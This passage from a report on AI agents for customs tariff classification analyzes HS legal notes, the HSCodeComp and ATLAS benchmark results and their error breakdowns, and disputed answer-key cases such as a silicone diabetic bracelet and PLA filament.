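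The zero for subheadings is misleading. Xia and colleagues take it as a sign that lower levels mainly refine choices made higher up, but the subheading notes in USITC's *Plastics and Articles Thereof* contain rules that move goods between subheadings. In a series with a subheading named "Other", a chemically modified polymer goes there unless another subheading covers it more specifically. In such a series, a name beginning with "poly", such as polyethylene, covers only polymers in which the named unit makes up at least 95 percent of the weight. This threshold doesn't appear in the subheading for polyethylene. An agent using the graph would have no exclusion rule to check at the subheading level.

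### What the embedding map measures

The map that Lan and colleagues made of chapter titles and notes also has technical limits. They turned the text into vectors with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose language model, and plotted them with t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbors together but can distort longer distances. A chapter that appears on the plot closer to another section's center than to its own may not be closer in the original vectors.

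Exclusion notes can also distort the map. The notes to Chapter 39 mention footwear, musical instruments, furniture and toys in order to exclude them, but the shared vocabulary may lead the model to place Chapter 39 closer to the chapters that cover those goods. By default the model also cuts off texts after roughly 200 words, so the map may leave out many of the exclusions for chapters with long notes. A better test would be to check whether experienced classifiers confuse the chapters that lie close together.

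### Polylactic acid filament

Polylactic acid (PLA) is a plastic made from plants such as corn, and many 3D printers use it as a thin filament. Suppose an agent has to classify PLA filament 1.75 mm in diameter. A search for the material leads to subheading 3907.70. The line for it in the Japan Tariff Association's *HS Code 3907.70* reads "Poly(lactic acid)" and doesn't mention shape or thickness.

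Under GRI 6, however, a classifier can compare subheadings only after choosing the heading. The Philippine National Trade Repository gives the relevant half of heading 3907 as "polycarbonates, alkyd resins, polyallyl esters and other polyesters, in primary forms". PLA is a polyester, but the filament must also be in a primary form, as defined in Note 6 to the chapter.

The Swiss and US texts of Note 6 both define primary forms as liquids and pastes, or "blocks of irregular shape, lumps, powders", granules, flakes "and similar bulk forms". The last phrase is open-ended, but a continuous filament of even thickness is not much like a lump or a powder. Heading 3907 therefore does not cover the filament, even though one of its subheadings names the exact material.

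Heading 3916 covers plastic "monofilament of which any cross-sectional dimension exceeds 1 mm", together with rods, sticks and profile shapes. The 1.75 mm PLA filament fits this description. But Note 2(p) excludes textile goods from Chapter 39, and plastic thread can be a textile. The agent therefore also needs Note 1(g) to Section XI, which excludes plastic monofilament thicker than 1 mm from the textile section and assigns it to Chapter 39, so the filament stays in heading 3916. Within that heading, polymers of ethylene and of vinyl chloride have their own subheadings, and PLA falls under "other plastics", 3916.90.

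CBP reached the same result in *The tariff classification of 3D printing filaments from China* (2018) for PLA filaments of 1.75 and 3 mm on spools. It also applied the thickness limit in *The tariff classification of monofilament racket strings from Taiwan* (2025), where it classified one polyester string under heading 3916 instead of the textile heading 5404 because the string was 1.29 mm thick.

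Heading 3916 allows goods to be surface-worked but "not otherwise worked", and does not specify how much working is too much. In *The tariff classification of coiled and uncoiled monofilaments from Canada* (1990), US customs put straight monofilament in heading 3916 but coiled monofilament in heading 3926, with other articles of plastics. The spools in the 2018 ruling did not move the filament to heading 3926. Winding a filament onto a spool is arguably just packing, whereas a permanent coil changes the product.

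The other steps are fairly precise, and the main difficulty is finding the texts. The WCO's *HS Nomenclature 2022 edition* (2022) has the notes to Section VII, which contains Chapter 39, in a separate file from the chapter. The note with the 1 mm limit is in another section, so an agent given all of Chapter 39 could still lack a rule it needs.

Zhang and colleagues use the same filament to illustrate the "form-priority architecture" of Chapter 39. The phrase is a useful summary, but an agent that searched the chapter notes for a general rule putting form before material would not find one. The result comes from the words "in primary forms" and the definition in Note 6. Their system loads the chapter notes before ranking the headings, but it still classified PLA filament under 3907.70, which their expert reviewer judged wrong.

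The name of the material can also mislead people. The importer in *The tariff classification of polylactic acid (PLA) bottles from China* asked CBP about heading 3907. CBP replied that a polymer is no longer in primary form once it is made into a finished product, and classified the bottles under 3923.30. CBSA's tariff divides Chapter 39 into two parts, the first titled "Primary forms" and the second covering waste, semi-manufactures and articles. These titles have no legal force, but they would have given the importer a reason to check.

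PLA has several other codes, depending on what a manufacturer makes from it. CBP put thin film in 3920.69 in *The tariff classification of PLA packaging film* (2009), and tableware in 3924.10 in *The tariff classification of biodegradable polylactic acid (PLA) utensils from China* (2023). In *The tariff classification of a plastic cupholder from Canada* (2025), it classified a wheelchair cupholder printed from PLA filament under 3926.90. *The tariff classification of polyether ether ketone pellets, plates, rods and filament* (2025) likewise uses four US codes in three headings for different forms of one polymer. An agent that classified all these goods by material would make the same mistake repeatedly.

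### Parts of machines

Heading 8503 covers "parts suitable for use solely or principally with" electric motors and generators, but the notes to Section XVI, which covers machinery, require another check before asking what a part is used for. Under Note 2(a), a part that is itself covered by a heading of Chapter 84 or 85 is always classified there, unless that heading is one for parts, such as 8503. Note 2(b) then classifies most remaining parts according to the machine they are mainly used with.

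A 2003 ruling that Lan and colleagues reproduce shows why the order matters. An importer wanted to classify gear boxes under heading 8411 as parts of turbines, explaining that they were used only with one model of turbine. CBP accepted that they might be turbine parts. But heading 8483 specifically covers gear boxes, so CBP classified them there under Note 2(a), at a duty of 2.5 percent, even though they had no other use.

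"Solely" is fairly clear, but "principally" is vague because the heading gives no minimum share of use. It is also unclear whether "suitable" refers to how buyers actually use a part or how they could use it. Note 2(a) avoids both questions for many common components. A ball bearing may fit hundreds of machines, but its main use is irrelevant because it has its own heading, 8482.

Some disputes about parts are therefore about the scope of another heading. Zhang and colleagues consider both 8503 and 8504 defensible for an electronic speed controller for a brushless motor. Heading 8504 covers static converters, which change one form of electric current into another. If the controller is a static converter, Note 2(a) puts it in 8504 and rules out 8503. The disagreement is then about the meaning of "static converter", and evidence about the controller's main use would not settle it.

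They also describe a dispute over whether a washing machine's control board belongs in heading 8537, for control panels, or in subheading 8450.90, for washing machine parts. Heading 8537 requires a board to have at least two switches, relays or similar devices of heading 8535 or 8536. If the product listing does not mention these components, an apparent disagreement about the rules may come partly from a missing fact.

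### Chains of cross-references

Heading 8537 is also part of a longer chain of cross-references. A metal door for an electrical control cabinet may fall in heading 8538, which covers parts suitable solely or principally for apparatus of headings 8535, 8536 or 8537. To decide whether the cabinet falls in 8537, an agent has to identify the devices inside it, and their headings depend on whether their voltage exceeds 1,000 volts. Heading 8537 also excludes switching apparatus of heading 8517, which covers telephones and network equipment and itself excludes transmission apparatus of four other headings. Not every cabinet door requires all these checks, but the agent has to know enough about the cabinet to tell which ones it can skip.

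Small error rates compound along such a chain. If an agent resolved each reference correctly 90 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get a whole four-step chain right about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The true rate would depend on the references and on whether one mistake made another more likely. The calculation shows that an agent can handle single rules well and still do badly on products that depend on several.

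A residual heading requires even more checks. An agent would have to rule out every other heading in Chapter 85 to justify choosing heading 8543, the residual heading for electrical machines.

### What "and", "or" and trailing phrases apply to

Cross-references identify which texts an agent should combine, but the grammar within a text can also be unclear. Linguists call it scope ambiguity when a word or phrase could apply to more or less of a sentence. The semicolon in heading 4202 is one example.

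Heading 8512 covers electrical lighting or signaling equipment, windscreen wipers, defrosters and demisters, "of a kind used for cycles or motor vehicles". If the quoted phrase applied only to demisters, the heading would cover all electrical lighting, including a bedside lamp, and leave little for the tariff's other lamp headings. The phrase must therefore apply to the whole list. The comma before it also supports this reading.

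In heading 3907, the drafters avoided the problem by putting the words "in primary forms" after each of the two groups of polymers, which are separated by a semicolon. Without the second mention, an importer could have argued that polyesters such as PLA qualified in any form.

An agent that translates headings into formal conditions can misread "and". Heading 8528 covers "monitors and projectors", but a product only has to be one of these, so the correct logical operator is "or". The word "or" can be less clear. Heading 8537 requires "two or more apparatus of heading 85.35 or 85.36". The natural reading is that any two such devices qualify, since the purpose is presumably to distinguish a panel from a single switch, but the grammar also allows a narrower reading in which both must come from the same heading.

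"Any" is ambiguous in a similar way. Heading 3916 requires that "any cross-sectional dimension exceeds 1 mm", which could mean at least one dimension or all of them. The difference matters for a flattened plastic filament measuring 0.8 mm by 1.2 mm. Heading 5404 covers synthetic monofilament only if "no cross-sectional dimension exceeds 1 mm", which excludes this filament. If "any" meant "all", neither heading would cover it, so "any" must mean "at least one". Comparing neighboring provisions in this way can resolve many scope ambiguities without a ruling.

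### Six competing dimensions

Zhang and colleagues argue that the main difficulty of classification is satisfying several kinds of rule at once. They identify six dimensions that recur throughout the tariff.

| Dimension | Question for the classifier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | What is it made of? | A racket string can count as plastic or textile |
| Form and processing state | Is it a raw material, a semi-finished good, a finished article or a part? | PLA granules and PLA filament have different headings |
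| Function and end-use | Is it for general use or for a specific purpose? | Heading 8512 covers lights for motor vehicles |
| Essential character | Which component makes a composite product what it is? | A soft toy contains an alarm clock |
| Part or whole | Does a component go with its machine or in its own heading? | A gear box serves only one turbine |
| Specific or residual | Does a heading name the product, or does only a general one cover it? | Self-adhesive plastic film has its own heading, 3919, ahead of 3926 |

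According to Zhang and colleagues, a language model that classifies a product in one step typically gets one dimension right, most often material, and ignores the rules on the others. It then gives a fluent explanation that cites real provisions. Classifying PLA filament under 3907.70 fits this description, because every statement about the material is true.

The six dimensions are the researchers' own summary and have no official ranking. Material, form and function are largely facts about the product, which a seller can supply. The other three concern how to choose between headings once those facts are known. Some of these choices follow from a definite rule, such as Note 2(a) to Section XVI, which an agent can apply if it has the text. Determining essential character still takes judgment, as in weighing the toy against its clock.

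## Benchmark tests of AI agents on tariff classification

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an answer key, which lets researchers compare AI systems on the same work. The most detailed one for tariff agents is HSCodeComp, the set of 632 marketplace products that Lan and colleagues assembled at the e-commerce company Alibaba. They released a preprint in October 2025 and a revised version at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In both versions, they name vague boundaries between categories as one of the main reasons the task is hard. AI systems score low on it, but some of the difficulty has other sources.

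### The products and the answer key

The researchers sampled products in line with sales on the marketplace, then dropped any product that shared both its marketplace category and its code with one already chosen. The remaining products cover 352 ten-digit codes in 27 of the tariff's 97 chapters, and 256 of those codes occur only once. Jewelry and accessories make up 17 percent of the products, and home and garden goods 13 percent. The mix is closer to online shopping than to international trade, which Lan and colleagues say it reflects. It includes no food or drink, so it doesn't test the rules on products such as tea or fish.

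Twenty-six experts, with more than five years' experience on average, wrote the answer key. Two of them coded each product independently. If their codes differed, a senior expert decided, and the team discarded the product if there was still no consensus. In the preprint, Lan and colleagues instead write that the team excluded a product if the senior expert found neither code valid. Neither account gives the number of discarded products.

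Discarding products that professionals cannot agree on makes the answer key more reliable, but those products are quite likely to be boundary cases. The benchmark therefore probably contains fewer disputes over unclear wording than a customs broker would encounter with the same kinds of goods.

Experts will naturally do well on products that other experts were able to agree on, which also affects the human score. Lan and colleagues give that score as 95.0 percent at ten digits, without describing a separate test. In a quality check, another senior expert recoded a tenth of the products and disagreed with 2 percent of the answers, or about one of the 63 products checked. Lan and colleagues put the cost of expert labeling at $1.38 per product, which covers less than two and a half minutes at the experts' hourly rate. Zhang and colleagues dispute many of the answers.

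The answer key is also tied to one version of the US tariff. The ACL paper gives that version's date as June 30, 2025 in one place and June 30, 2024 in another. An agent that looked up a newer version could give the currently correct code and still be marked wrong.

### Scores with and without tools

Lan and colleagues tested 14 language models without tools, six open-source agent frameworks and three commercial research agents. A framework is software that lets a model call tools repeatedly before answering. All six frameworks used OpenAI's GPT-5 and had tools to search the web, the tariff text and CROSS. The table shows the percentage of products with the correct code at each level for some of these systems.

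| System | 2 digits | 4 digits | 6 digits | 8 digits | 10 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolAgents framework with GPT-5, text and pictures | 82.06 | 72.06 | 62.38 | 52.38 | 46.83 |
| SmolAgents framework with GPT-5, text only | 82.28 | 70.89 | 59.81 | 49.05 | 42.72 |
| GPT-5 without tools, text and pictures | 82.12 | 70.89 | 59.97 | 41.46 | 29.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 without tools, text and pictures | 78.80 | 64.08 | 45.25 | 22.63 | 11.23 |
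| o3-mini without tools, text only | 77.22 | 56.17 | 24.53 | 6.65 | 1.27 |

The best agent's score has a 95 percent confidence interval of 42.9 to 50.7 percent. This overlaps with the interval for another framework, AWorld, which scored 41.3 percent, so the ranking of the leading agents is uncertain. The gap between any of their scores and a score of 95 percent is much too large to be due to chance.

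Tools did not change GPT-5's score at two digits, but they added about two points at six digits and more than 17 at ten. Without tools, the model has to choose among almost 20,000 US statistical numbers from memory. Much of its low ten-digit score without tools therefore reflects poor recall of the schedule, which clearer wording would not fix.

The comparison with commercial agents is less informative, because the researchers had to run the commercial agents by hand and used only 49 products. The open-source agents SmolAgents and AWorld each classified 21 correctly, Gemini Deep Research 20, Manus 15 and Grok DeepSearch 13. Lan and colleagues conclude that the open-source agents follow rules better, but each classified only one more product correctly than Gemini did.

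Adding pictures is a small test of whether missing product facts cause errors, since a photograph can show a material or surface that the seller did not mention. Pictures raised the score of SmolAgents with GPT-5 by 4.1 points, but changed the scores of three other models in the same framework by only −0.1 to +1.0 points. When GPT-5 worked without tools, pictures corrected its classification of 6.42 percent of the products but caused it to misclassify 6.17 percent that it had classified correctly from text. Some errors clearly come from missing facts, but a picture often fails to supply the right fact or misleads the model.

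### Where the best agent goes wrong

Conditional accuracy, the share of products correct at one level that are still correct at the next, shows which step causes most trouble. For the best agent, Lan and colleagues report 82.06 percent for the chapter, 87.81 percent from chapter to heading, 86.57 percent from heading to subheading and 75.07 percent from there to ten digits. Multiplying these gives the overall score:

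0.8206 × 0.8781 × 0.8657 × 0.7507 ≈ 0.468

The last factor covers two levels of the US tariff, eight digits and ten, which may be why it looks like the weakest step. The separate eight-digit score allows the two levels to be split. The counts below assume 630 products because the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of products out of 630 but not out of 632.

| Step | Correct before | Correct after | Lost | Success rate |
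|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter (2 digits) | 630 | 517 | 113 | 82.1% |
| Heading (4 digits) | 517 | 454 | 63 | 87.8% |
| Subheading (6 digits) | 454 | 393 | 61 | 86.6% |
| US duty line (8 digits) | 393 | 330 | 63 | 84.0% |
| US statistical number (10 digits) | 330 | 295 | 35 | 89.4% |

The agent's success rate is thus fairly steady from step to step and highest at the last one. Slightly more than half of its 335 errors (176) begin at the heading. These errors depend on heading terms, legal notes and essential character. Another 98 arise only in the national digits. Of those, 35 appear only in the statistical digits and usually cost the importer nothing.

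Lan and colleagues also report conditional accuracy averaged over all their systems, which was 75.16 percent for headings and 64.78 percent for subheadings. They attribute the drop to the larger number of rules at six digits and "their vague descriptions". For the best agent, however, the drop was only 1.2 points.

The average covers 25 configurations, some of them very weak. Nemotron-32B, a small model without tools, got 5.70 percent of headings and 0.16 percent of subheadings right. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 72.74 percent at the heading step to 43.67 percent at the subheading step. All the systems had to choose among the same subheadings, so the wording alone cannot account for such different drops. These two models had no tariff text in front of them, so a weaker ability to interpret vague text is an unlikely explanation too. GPT-5 without tools also had no tariff text, and its conditional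 accuracy fell by less than two points. How well a model remembers the schedule seems a better explanation for most of the average drop.

The agent might be expected to do better at six digits than at four, because by Xia and colleagues' count a heading has far fewer subheadings on average than a chapter has headings, but it does not. Vague wording could be one reason, along with missing facts about materials or dimensions, so the result does not show that subheadings are as clear as headings.

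### Blaming the wording

The two versions of the paper also differ in how they explain wrong rule application, one of six kinds of failure they illustrate with examples. In the preprint, Lan and colleagues say that models often miss or misuse tariff rules "due to their ambiguous descriptions". In the main text of the ACL version, they instead say that agents fail to work out which rule takes precedence, though the earlier sentence remains in an appendix. An agent can get precedence wrong even when both rules are clear, for example by considering what a gear box is used for before checking whether another heading names it.

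Neither version counts how often each of the six failures occurs. Even with those counts, the benchmark could not measure the effect of vague wording, because every agent classifies the same products under the same tariff wording. To measure that effect, researchers would have to change only the wording of a rule. Lan and colleagues did test agents with and without some of the rule texts, but removing a text takes away its clear parts as well as its vague ones.

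A simpler check would be to sort the products by the wording of the headings that compete for them. If agents did much worse with headings that use the word "similar" than with headings that set a weight limit, and the listings were equally complete, that would be some evidence that the wording causes errors. Lan and colleagues instead break their results down by marketplace category. Every system failed on 71 percent of men's clothing and 58 percent of women's clothing, though these groups contain only 14 and 24 products. Clothing codes depend heavily on whether the fabric is knitted and what fiber it contains, so incomplete listings may well explain some of the failures.

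### Invalid codes and valid but wrong ones

The preprint divides wrong answers into four types: outdated codes, codes that never existed, valid codes that differ from the answer key, and other failures such as a badly formatted answer. Vague wording is very unlikely to cause an agent to use an outdated code or invent one, so the first two types give a rough idea of how many errors are unrelated to interpretation.

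Lan and colleagues report that GPT-5, without tools or pictures, gave 449 wrong answers, of which 104 were outdated codes and 93 were non-existent codes, together 44 percent of the total. When the model could look up the schedule through SmolAgents, these counts fell to 34 and 10, out of 362 wrong answers. The agent classified 87 more products correctly than the model alone, and 56 of these came from the net reduction in outdated and non-existent codes.

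The remaining errors, nearly all of them valid but wrong codes, rose from 252 to 318. Many products that had received an impossible code now received a real code that the experts had not chosen. Unclear wording can therefore account for at most 318 of this agent's 362 errors, or 88 percent. The true share must be lower, because some of the 318 came from missing product facts, overlooked notes or mistakes in the answer key.

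Software can prevent a model from giving invented codes. *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026), a study of small language models for ports with little computing power, restricts the model's output to codes in the HS. The paper distinguishes answers that are not six digits long from six-digit codes that are not in the HS, and this kind of restriction prevents both. The restriction does not determine which of the valid codes is right.

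### Finding the heading and choosing it

An agent can return a valid but wrong code because it never found the right heading, or because it found that heading and chose another. Zhang and colleagues' system can distinguish these errors because it follows a fixed sequence of steps and records which headings remain at each stage. They ran it on HSCodeComp with Qwen3.6-plus, a newer model than those in the original tests. They scored only the six digits that all countries share, since the system is built for the Chinese tariff.

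The system's first choice was correct for 75.0 percent of products at four digits and 64.2 percent at six. These rates are two or three percentage points higher than those of Lan and colleagues' best agent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The system's final three candidates included the correct four-digit heading for 91.5 percent of products.

| Where the system lost the correct heading | Errors |
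|---|---|
| The search did not retrieve it | 35 |
| The first shortlist dropped it | 3 |
| The ranking with legal notes dropped it | 16 |
| The ranking with legal notes kept it but preferred another | 102 |
| The final scoring overrode it | 2 |
| Total | 158 |

Search failures account for 22 percent of these errors. In about two thirds of them, the system had the right heading and the relevant notes available but ranked another heading first. Zhang and colleagues think the system missed priority rules, such as the rule that specific headings come before general ones, though they also suspect that several headings were defensible in many of these cases.

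The test was repeated with Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model from the same family. Given the same products, notes and instructions, the two models chose different headings for 16 percent of products. In each of these cases, at least one of the headings differs from the answer key, so some errors depend on the model as well as on the rules.

### Voting, self-review and longer reasoning

Lan and colleagues ran SmolAgents up to 16 times and took the most common answer, but found almost no improvement at any level. This suggests that the errors were mostly not random, since taking the most common answer should remove many random errors.

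Taking the majority answer from repeated runs makes an agent's most likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is correct. Suppose an agent is choosing between two codes and picks the right one with probability *p* in each run, independently of the other runs. With 15 runs, the majority is right 79 percent of the time if *p* is 0.6, but 21 percent of the time if *p* is 0.4. If *p* is 0.9 for half the products and 0.1 for the other half, a single run scores 50 percent on average. Voting also scores 50 percent on average, because it gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong.

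A shared misreading makes *p* very low. An agent that always treats the bracketed examples in heading 8536 as a complete list will misclassify a circuit breaker in all 16 runs. A flat voting curve shows that errors are consistent, but misreading is only one possible cause. An agent may also guess a missing weight the same way every time, or the answer key may contain an error that counts against every run.

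Asking the agent to review its own work did not help either. Accuracy fell from 42.72 to 42.57 percent, a difference of one product. The same model did the review using the same facts and rules, so there was little reason to expect a different reading.

More reasoning lowered the score of another framework, WebSailor. Its standard instructions encourage long deliberation before each use of a tool, and with them it scored 35.44 percent. It scored 37.34 percent with moderate reasoning and 40.82 percent when it went straight to the tools, classifying 34 more products correctly than with the standard instructions. According to Lan and colleagues, WebSailor often reasoned its way to a full ten-digit code before looking anything up, then based its searches on that code. The experiment therefore shows the harm of reasoning before the agent has the relevant text. Careful reasoning might still help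 once the agent has found a heading and its notes.

Voting can work better when it happens at each step. In *Knowing When to Ask*, a 2026 workshop paper from Amazon Web Services, Gao, Kang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 work down the US tariff one level at a time. Taking the majority answer from three attempts at every level raised ten-digit accuracy from 50.8 to 59.5 percent. A random error at the chapter level normally makes every level below it wrong too, and a vote there can catch it. However, the researchers also describe disagreement between the attempts as a trigger for a clarifying question, so extra information may explain part of the gain.

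### Tests built from customs rulings

Marketplace listings leave out many facts about a product, whereas a customs ruling normally describes it in enough detail for customs to classify it. Testing agents on rulings should therefore reduce the problem of missing facts. *Benchmarking Harmonized Tariff Schedule Classification Models* (Judy, 2024) reports a small test of this kind, with four commercial tools and 100 rulings.

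In *ATLAS*, Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025) collected 18,731 US rulings covering 2,992 codes. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to turn each ruling into a product description, a line of reasoning and a code. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on most of the rulings and kept 200 for the final test.

| Model | Correct at 6 digits | Correct at 10 digits | Ten-digit successes as a share of six-digit successes |
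|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B trained on rulings | 115 of 200 (57.5%) | 80 of 200 (40.0%) | 70% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 111 of 200 (55.5%) | 50 of 200 (25.0%) | 45% |

At six digits, the trained model is only four products ahead. Nearly all its advantage comes from the US-specific digits that follow, where it helps greatly to have learned which codes exist and which are common. There is little sign that training on thousands of worked decisions made the model better at choosing between headings. The test also covered only 200 products, so the 40 percent score has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

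GPT-5 scores about the same on the two benchmarks at six digits, with 55.5 percent on rulings and 56.3 percent on the text of marketplace listings. Missing facts are probably not the only obstacle, because rulings describe the goods more fully and GPT-5 should otherwise do much better on them. Rulings probably also include more boundary cases, since importers tend to ask for one when a code is in doubt. The fuller descriptions and harder questions may roughly cancel out, but the size of either effect cannot be determined from the two scores.

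A model trained on rulings can still fail on shop listings. Lan and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on 175,000 rulings and had it predict ten-digit codes directly for the listings in HSCodeComp. It got 0.16 percent right, or one product, and they concluded that direct prediction is infeasible. The ATLAS model, which is about nine times larger, also predicts codes without searching. It got 40 percent right, but on descriptions from the same kind of document as its training data. The smaller model may have failed because of its size or because shop listings differ from rulings.

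Public rulings are also weak test material because a system may be able to look up the answer. Harmonize.ai, which sells classification software, reports in *Evidence & Methodology* that its system got 193 of 200 codes right (96.5 percent) on the ATLAS test. The system searches an index of 73,962 CBP rulings, and the test products come from the same database. Unless the company removed those 200 rulings from its index, the score mostly measures whether the system can find the right document.

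### Agents that can ask questions

Gao and colleagues tested agents that can ask about a product instead of guessing. They took 1,181 products from public US Customs and Border Protection rulings and had nine models work through a graph of the US tariff. At each level, the agent scored possible next moves from 0 to 100, such as going down to a subheading, going back or asking a question. If asking a question scored at least 10, a second model answered it and the agent scored its options again.

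In one condition, the answering model could consult the official ruling, including the tariff description of the correct code, with the digits hidden. In the other, it had only the product description. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67.0 percent at ten digits in the first condition and 48.2 percent in the second. An agent that did not use the scoring method, and whose occasional questions were also answered without the ruling, scored 49.2 percent, so asking questions helped only when the answering model had information the agent lacked.

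The gap of 18.8 points reflects both missing facts and judgments about how to apply the rules. A fact was missing in the case of a novelty umbrella shaped like an animal. The agent asked whether it would keep off rain, and the answer was yes with the ruling and no without it. In another case, the agent asked whether the plastic coating or the textile base gave an artificial flower its essential character. That is the legal question itself, and the ruling had already decided it.

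With answers based on the rulings, the score of the weaker model DeepSeek V3 rose from 41.4 to 68.9 percent, slightly above the score for Claude Opus 4.6. Because the answers lifted a weaker model past a stronger one, they probably contain a good part of the classification. For the same reason, the 69.3 percent that Gao and colleagues report on HSCodeComp, which they treat as an upper bound, is not comparable with the 46.83 percent of an agent that had to find everything itself.

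Without that help, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.3 percent at six digits on rulings, close to the 62.4 percent that GPT-5 with SmolAgents scored on marketplace goods. This was its score even though the graph included short, plain-language explanations of each category, written by another model. Neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor Qwen3.6-plus was among the strongest models by late 2026, so these scores do not show what the best current agents can do.

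Gao and colleagues also sorted, by cause of error, the 390 products that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong even when it could get answers from the rulings. They attributed 31 percent to choosing a wrong branch before asking anything, and 27 percent to answers that were correct but not specific enough. They called the other 42 percent, about 14 percent of all the products tested, "genuine ambiguity". This category covers products that need expertise that no answer could supply, such as composites of several materials. It includes disputes over essential character, but also products for which a specialist would find the rules clear.

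## Review of individual errors and disputed answer keys

When an agent's code differs from the answer key, either could be wrong. To find out which, a reviewer has to check the product listing, the agent's reasoning and the legal text. In the HSCodeComp preprint, Lan and colleagues describe four errors in enough detail for a reviewer to do this.

| Product | Agent | Answer key | Diagnosis by Lan and colleagues |
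|---|---|---|---|
| Silicone "Type 2 Diabetic" bracelet | 7117.90.7500, imitation jewelry of plastics | 3926.90.9989, other articles of plastics | Wrong rule application |
| Imitation-leather half case for a camera | Heading 4202, cases and containers | 3926.90.9989, other articles of plastics | Premature decision |
| Decorative PVC stickers | 4911.91.4040, printed pictures | 3919.10.2055, self-adhesive plastic in rolls | Misled by marketing terms |
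| Disposable gloves | 4015.19.1010, rubber gloves | 3926.20.1020, plastic gloves | Lack of domain knowledge |

All four answers in the key are in Chapter 39, with plastics.

### The diabetic bracelet

The first product is a soft silicone bracelet with a diabetes warning, priced at $1.71. The seller gives its style as "trendy" and its function as "none".

Lan and colleagues write that the agent wrongly classified the bracelet by its form. They argue that the words "Type 2 Diabetic" make it a medical alert device, so its essential character comes from its function and the law excludes it from Chapter 71. They attribute such errors to ambiguous rules, so it matters whether the agent was wrong.

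In the World Customs Organization's text, Note 11 to Chapter 71 defines imitation jewelry as jewelry described in Note 9(a) that contains no pearls or precious stones and no precious metal except as plating or minor parts. Note 9(a) covers "any small objects of personal adornment" and lists rings, bracelets and necklaces among its examples. Note 11 excludes buttons, dress combs, hair slides and hairpins. Note 3 excludes a longer list of goods from the whole chapter, including textiles, footwear, umbrellas, scientific instruments and watches. Neither note excludes an article for being useful or for being plastic.

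Because Chapter 39 excludes imitation jewelry, the bracelet belongs in 7117 if it fits both headings. This follows from GRI 1, so a classifier never reaches the essential character test that Lan and colleagues rely on. That test would also not suit the bracelet, because the listing gives silicone as the only material.

The remaining question is whether a medical alert bracelet is an object of personal adornment. That phrase is vague, and the list of examples adds an ambiguity because it could cover every bracelet or only those that people wear as adornment. CBP has used both readings.

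CBP used the narrower one in *Classification of a Medical ID Band/Bracelet, Item Number 407238* (2006). The pharmacy chain CVS wanted to import a blue silicone bracelet with a metal clasp and removable bands printed "Diabetic", "Asthmatic" and so on. CBP stated that heading 7117 excludes bracelets designed solely for function. It classified this one as imitation jewelry because the bracelet was brightly colored, looked like bracelets that CBP had already classified as jewelry, and without the bands was not an obvious sign of a medical condition.

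An expert could use that reasoning to defend the answer key, since the warning on the marketplace bracelet is presumably permanent. However, CBP took the broader reading in *Modification of NY G82337; Classification of Certain Medical Alert Bracelets* (2016). A commenter had argued that medical alert bracelets are utilitarian and so cannot be jewelry, and Lan and colleagues make essentially the same argument. CBP disagreed because Note 9(a) lists bracelets, and it saw no need to "reach the question of utility". The bracelets in that case were made of nylon, rubber and metal, but CBP's reasoning on this point would apply equally to silicone.

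The three rulings the agent cited all exist and support its code. One is the CVS decision, whose printed date must be wrong, since it answers a letter from July 2007. In *The tariff classification of silicone wristband from China* (2010), CBP put a "Trendy Bendy" wristband in 7117.90.7500. The third, CBP's ruling N121391, uses that code for silicone wristbands worth more than 20 cents a dozen and another code for cheaper ones. The agent also applied this threshold, calculating that bracelets at $1.71 each cost $20.52 a dozen. CBP later cited the same three rulings when it found that silicone wristbands match the examples in the note, "specifically bracelets".

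CBP reached the same result in 2014 for a silicone emergency identification bracelet. In the United Kingdom, HMRC's *Information for ruling 600011029* (2024) classifies a plain silicone wristband under the same six digits, 7117.90.

The code in the answer key does apply to some silicone bands. In *Reconsideration of Headquarters Ruling Letter H186959* (2014), CBP considered the size, shape, construction and use of thirteen products from one importer. It classified wristbands with messages such as "SUPER READER" as imitation jewelry, free of duty, even though two of the samples broke when stretched over a wrist. It classified bands that held together papers, or a T-shirt and a cap, as other articles of plastics, at 5.3 percent. CBP had also used that code in *Internal Advice 10/026; classification of shaped silicone bands* (2011). A band made and sold as a bracelet is much closer to the wristbands.

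The legal text and the rulings therefore favor the agent's answer. The "for example" list names the product, so it makes the boundary clearer and is the strongest evidence for the classification.

### The camera case

The second product is a half case of polyurethane (PU) imitation leather for an Olympus camera. Lan and colleagues publish the agent's first search instead of its final code. They conclude that the agent committed to heading 4202 and ignored that PU leather is plastic. But the agent searched for camera cases with an "outer surface of plastic sheeting", so it had taken the material into account.

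A camera case can fall under heading 4202 even if it is plastic. The heading lists camera cases before the semicolon, where no material requirement applies, and Chapter 39 excludes containers of heading 4202. Lan and colleagues therefore give a poor reason for the answer in the key.

A better argument for that answer is that a half case resembles the phone cases in *Otter*, which the Federal Circuit classified as articles of plastic partly because the phone remained in use. A half case typically covers only the lower part of a camera and stays on while the owner takes pictures. But the court was interpreting "similar containers", whereas the heading names camera cases. It is unclear whether "camera cases" includes something that leaves much of the camera exposed, just as it was unclear whether the term included GoPro's housings. This is plausibly a boundary case, and either code is defensible.

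### The PVC stickers

The third listing offers PVC stickers for scrapbooking. Under Note 2 to Section VII, which CBP quotes in its 2014 decision on silicone bands, printed plastic articles go to Chapter 49, with printed matter, if the printing is not "merely incidental to the primary use of the goods". But the note exempts goods of headings 3918 and 3919, which stay in Chapter 39 however important the printing is. Heading 3919 covers self-adhesive sheets, film and other flat shapes of plastic.

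CBP applied the "merely incidental" test to the bands that held papers together. The importer argued that they were advertising material because one had "Walt Disney World" printed on it. CBP replied that the printed products in its earlier advertising rulings only carried a message, while these bands also held things together. By that standard, the printing on a decorative sticker is not merely incidental, so the sticker goes to Chapter 49 unless heading 3919 covers it.

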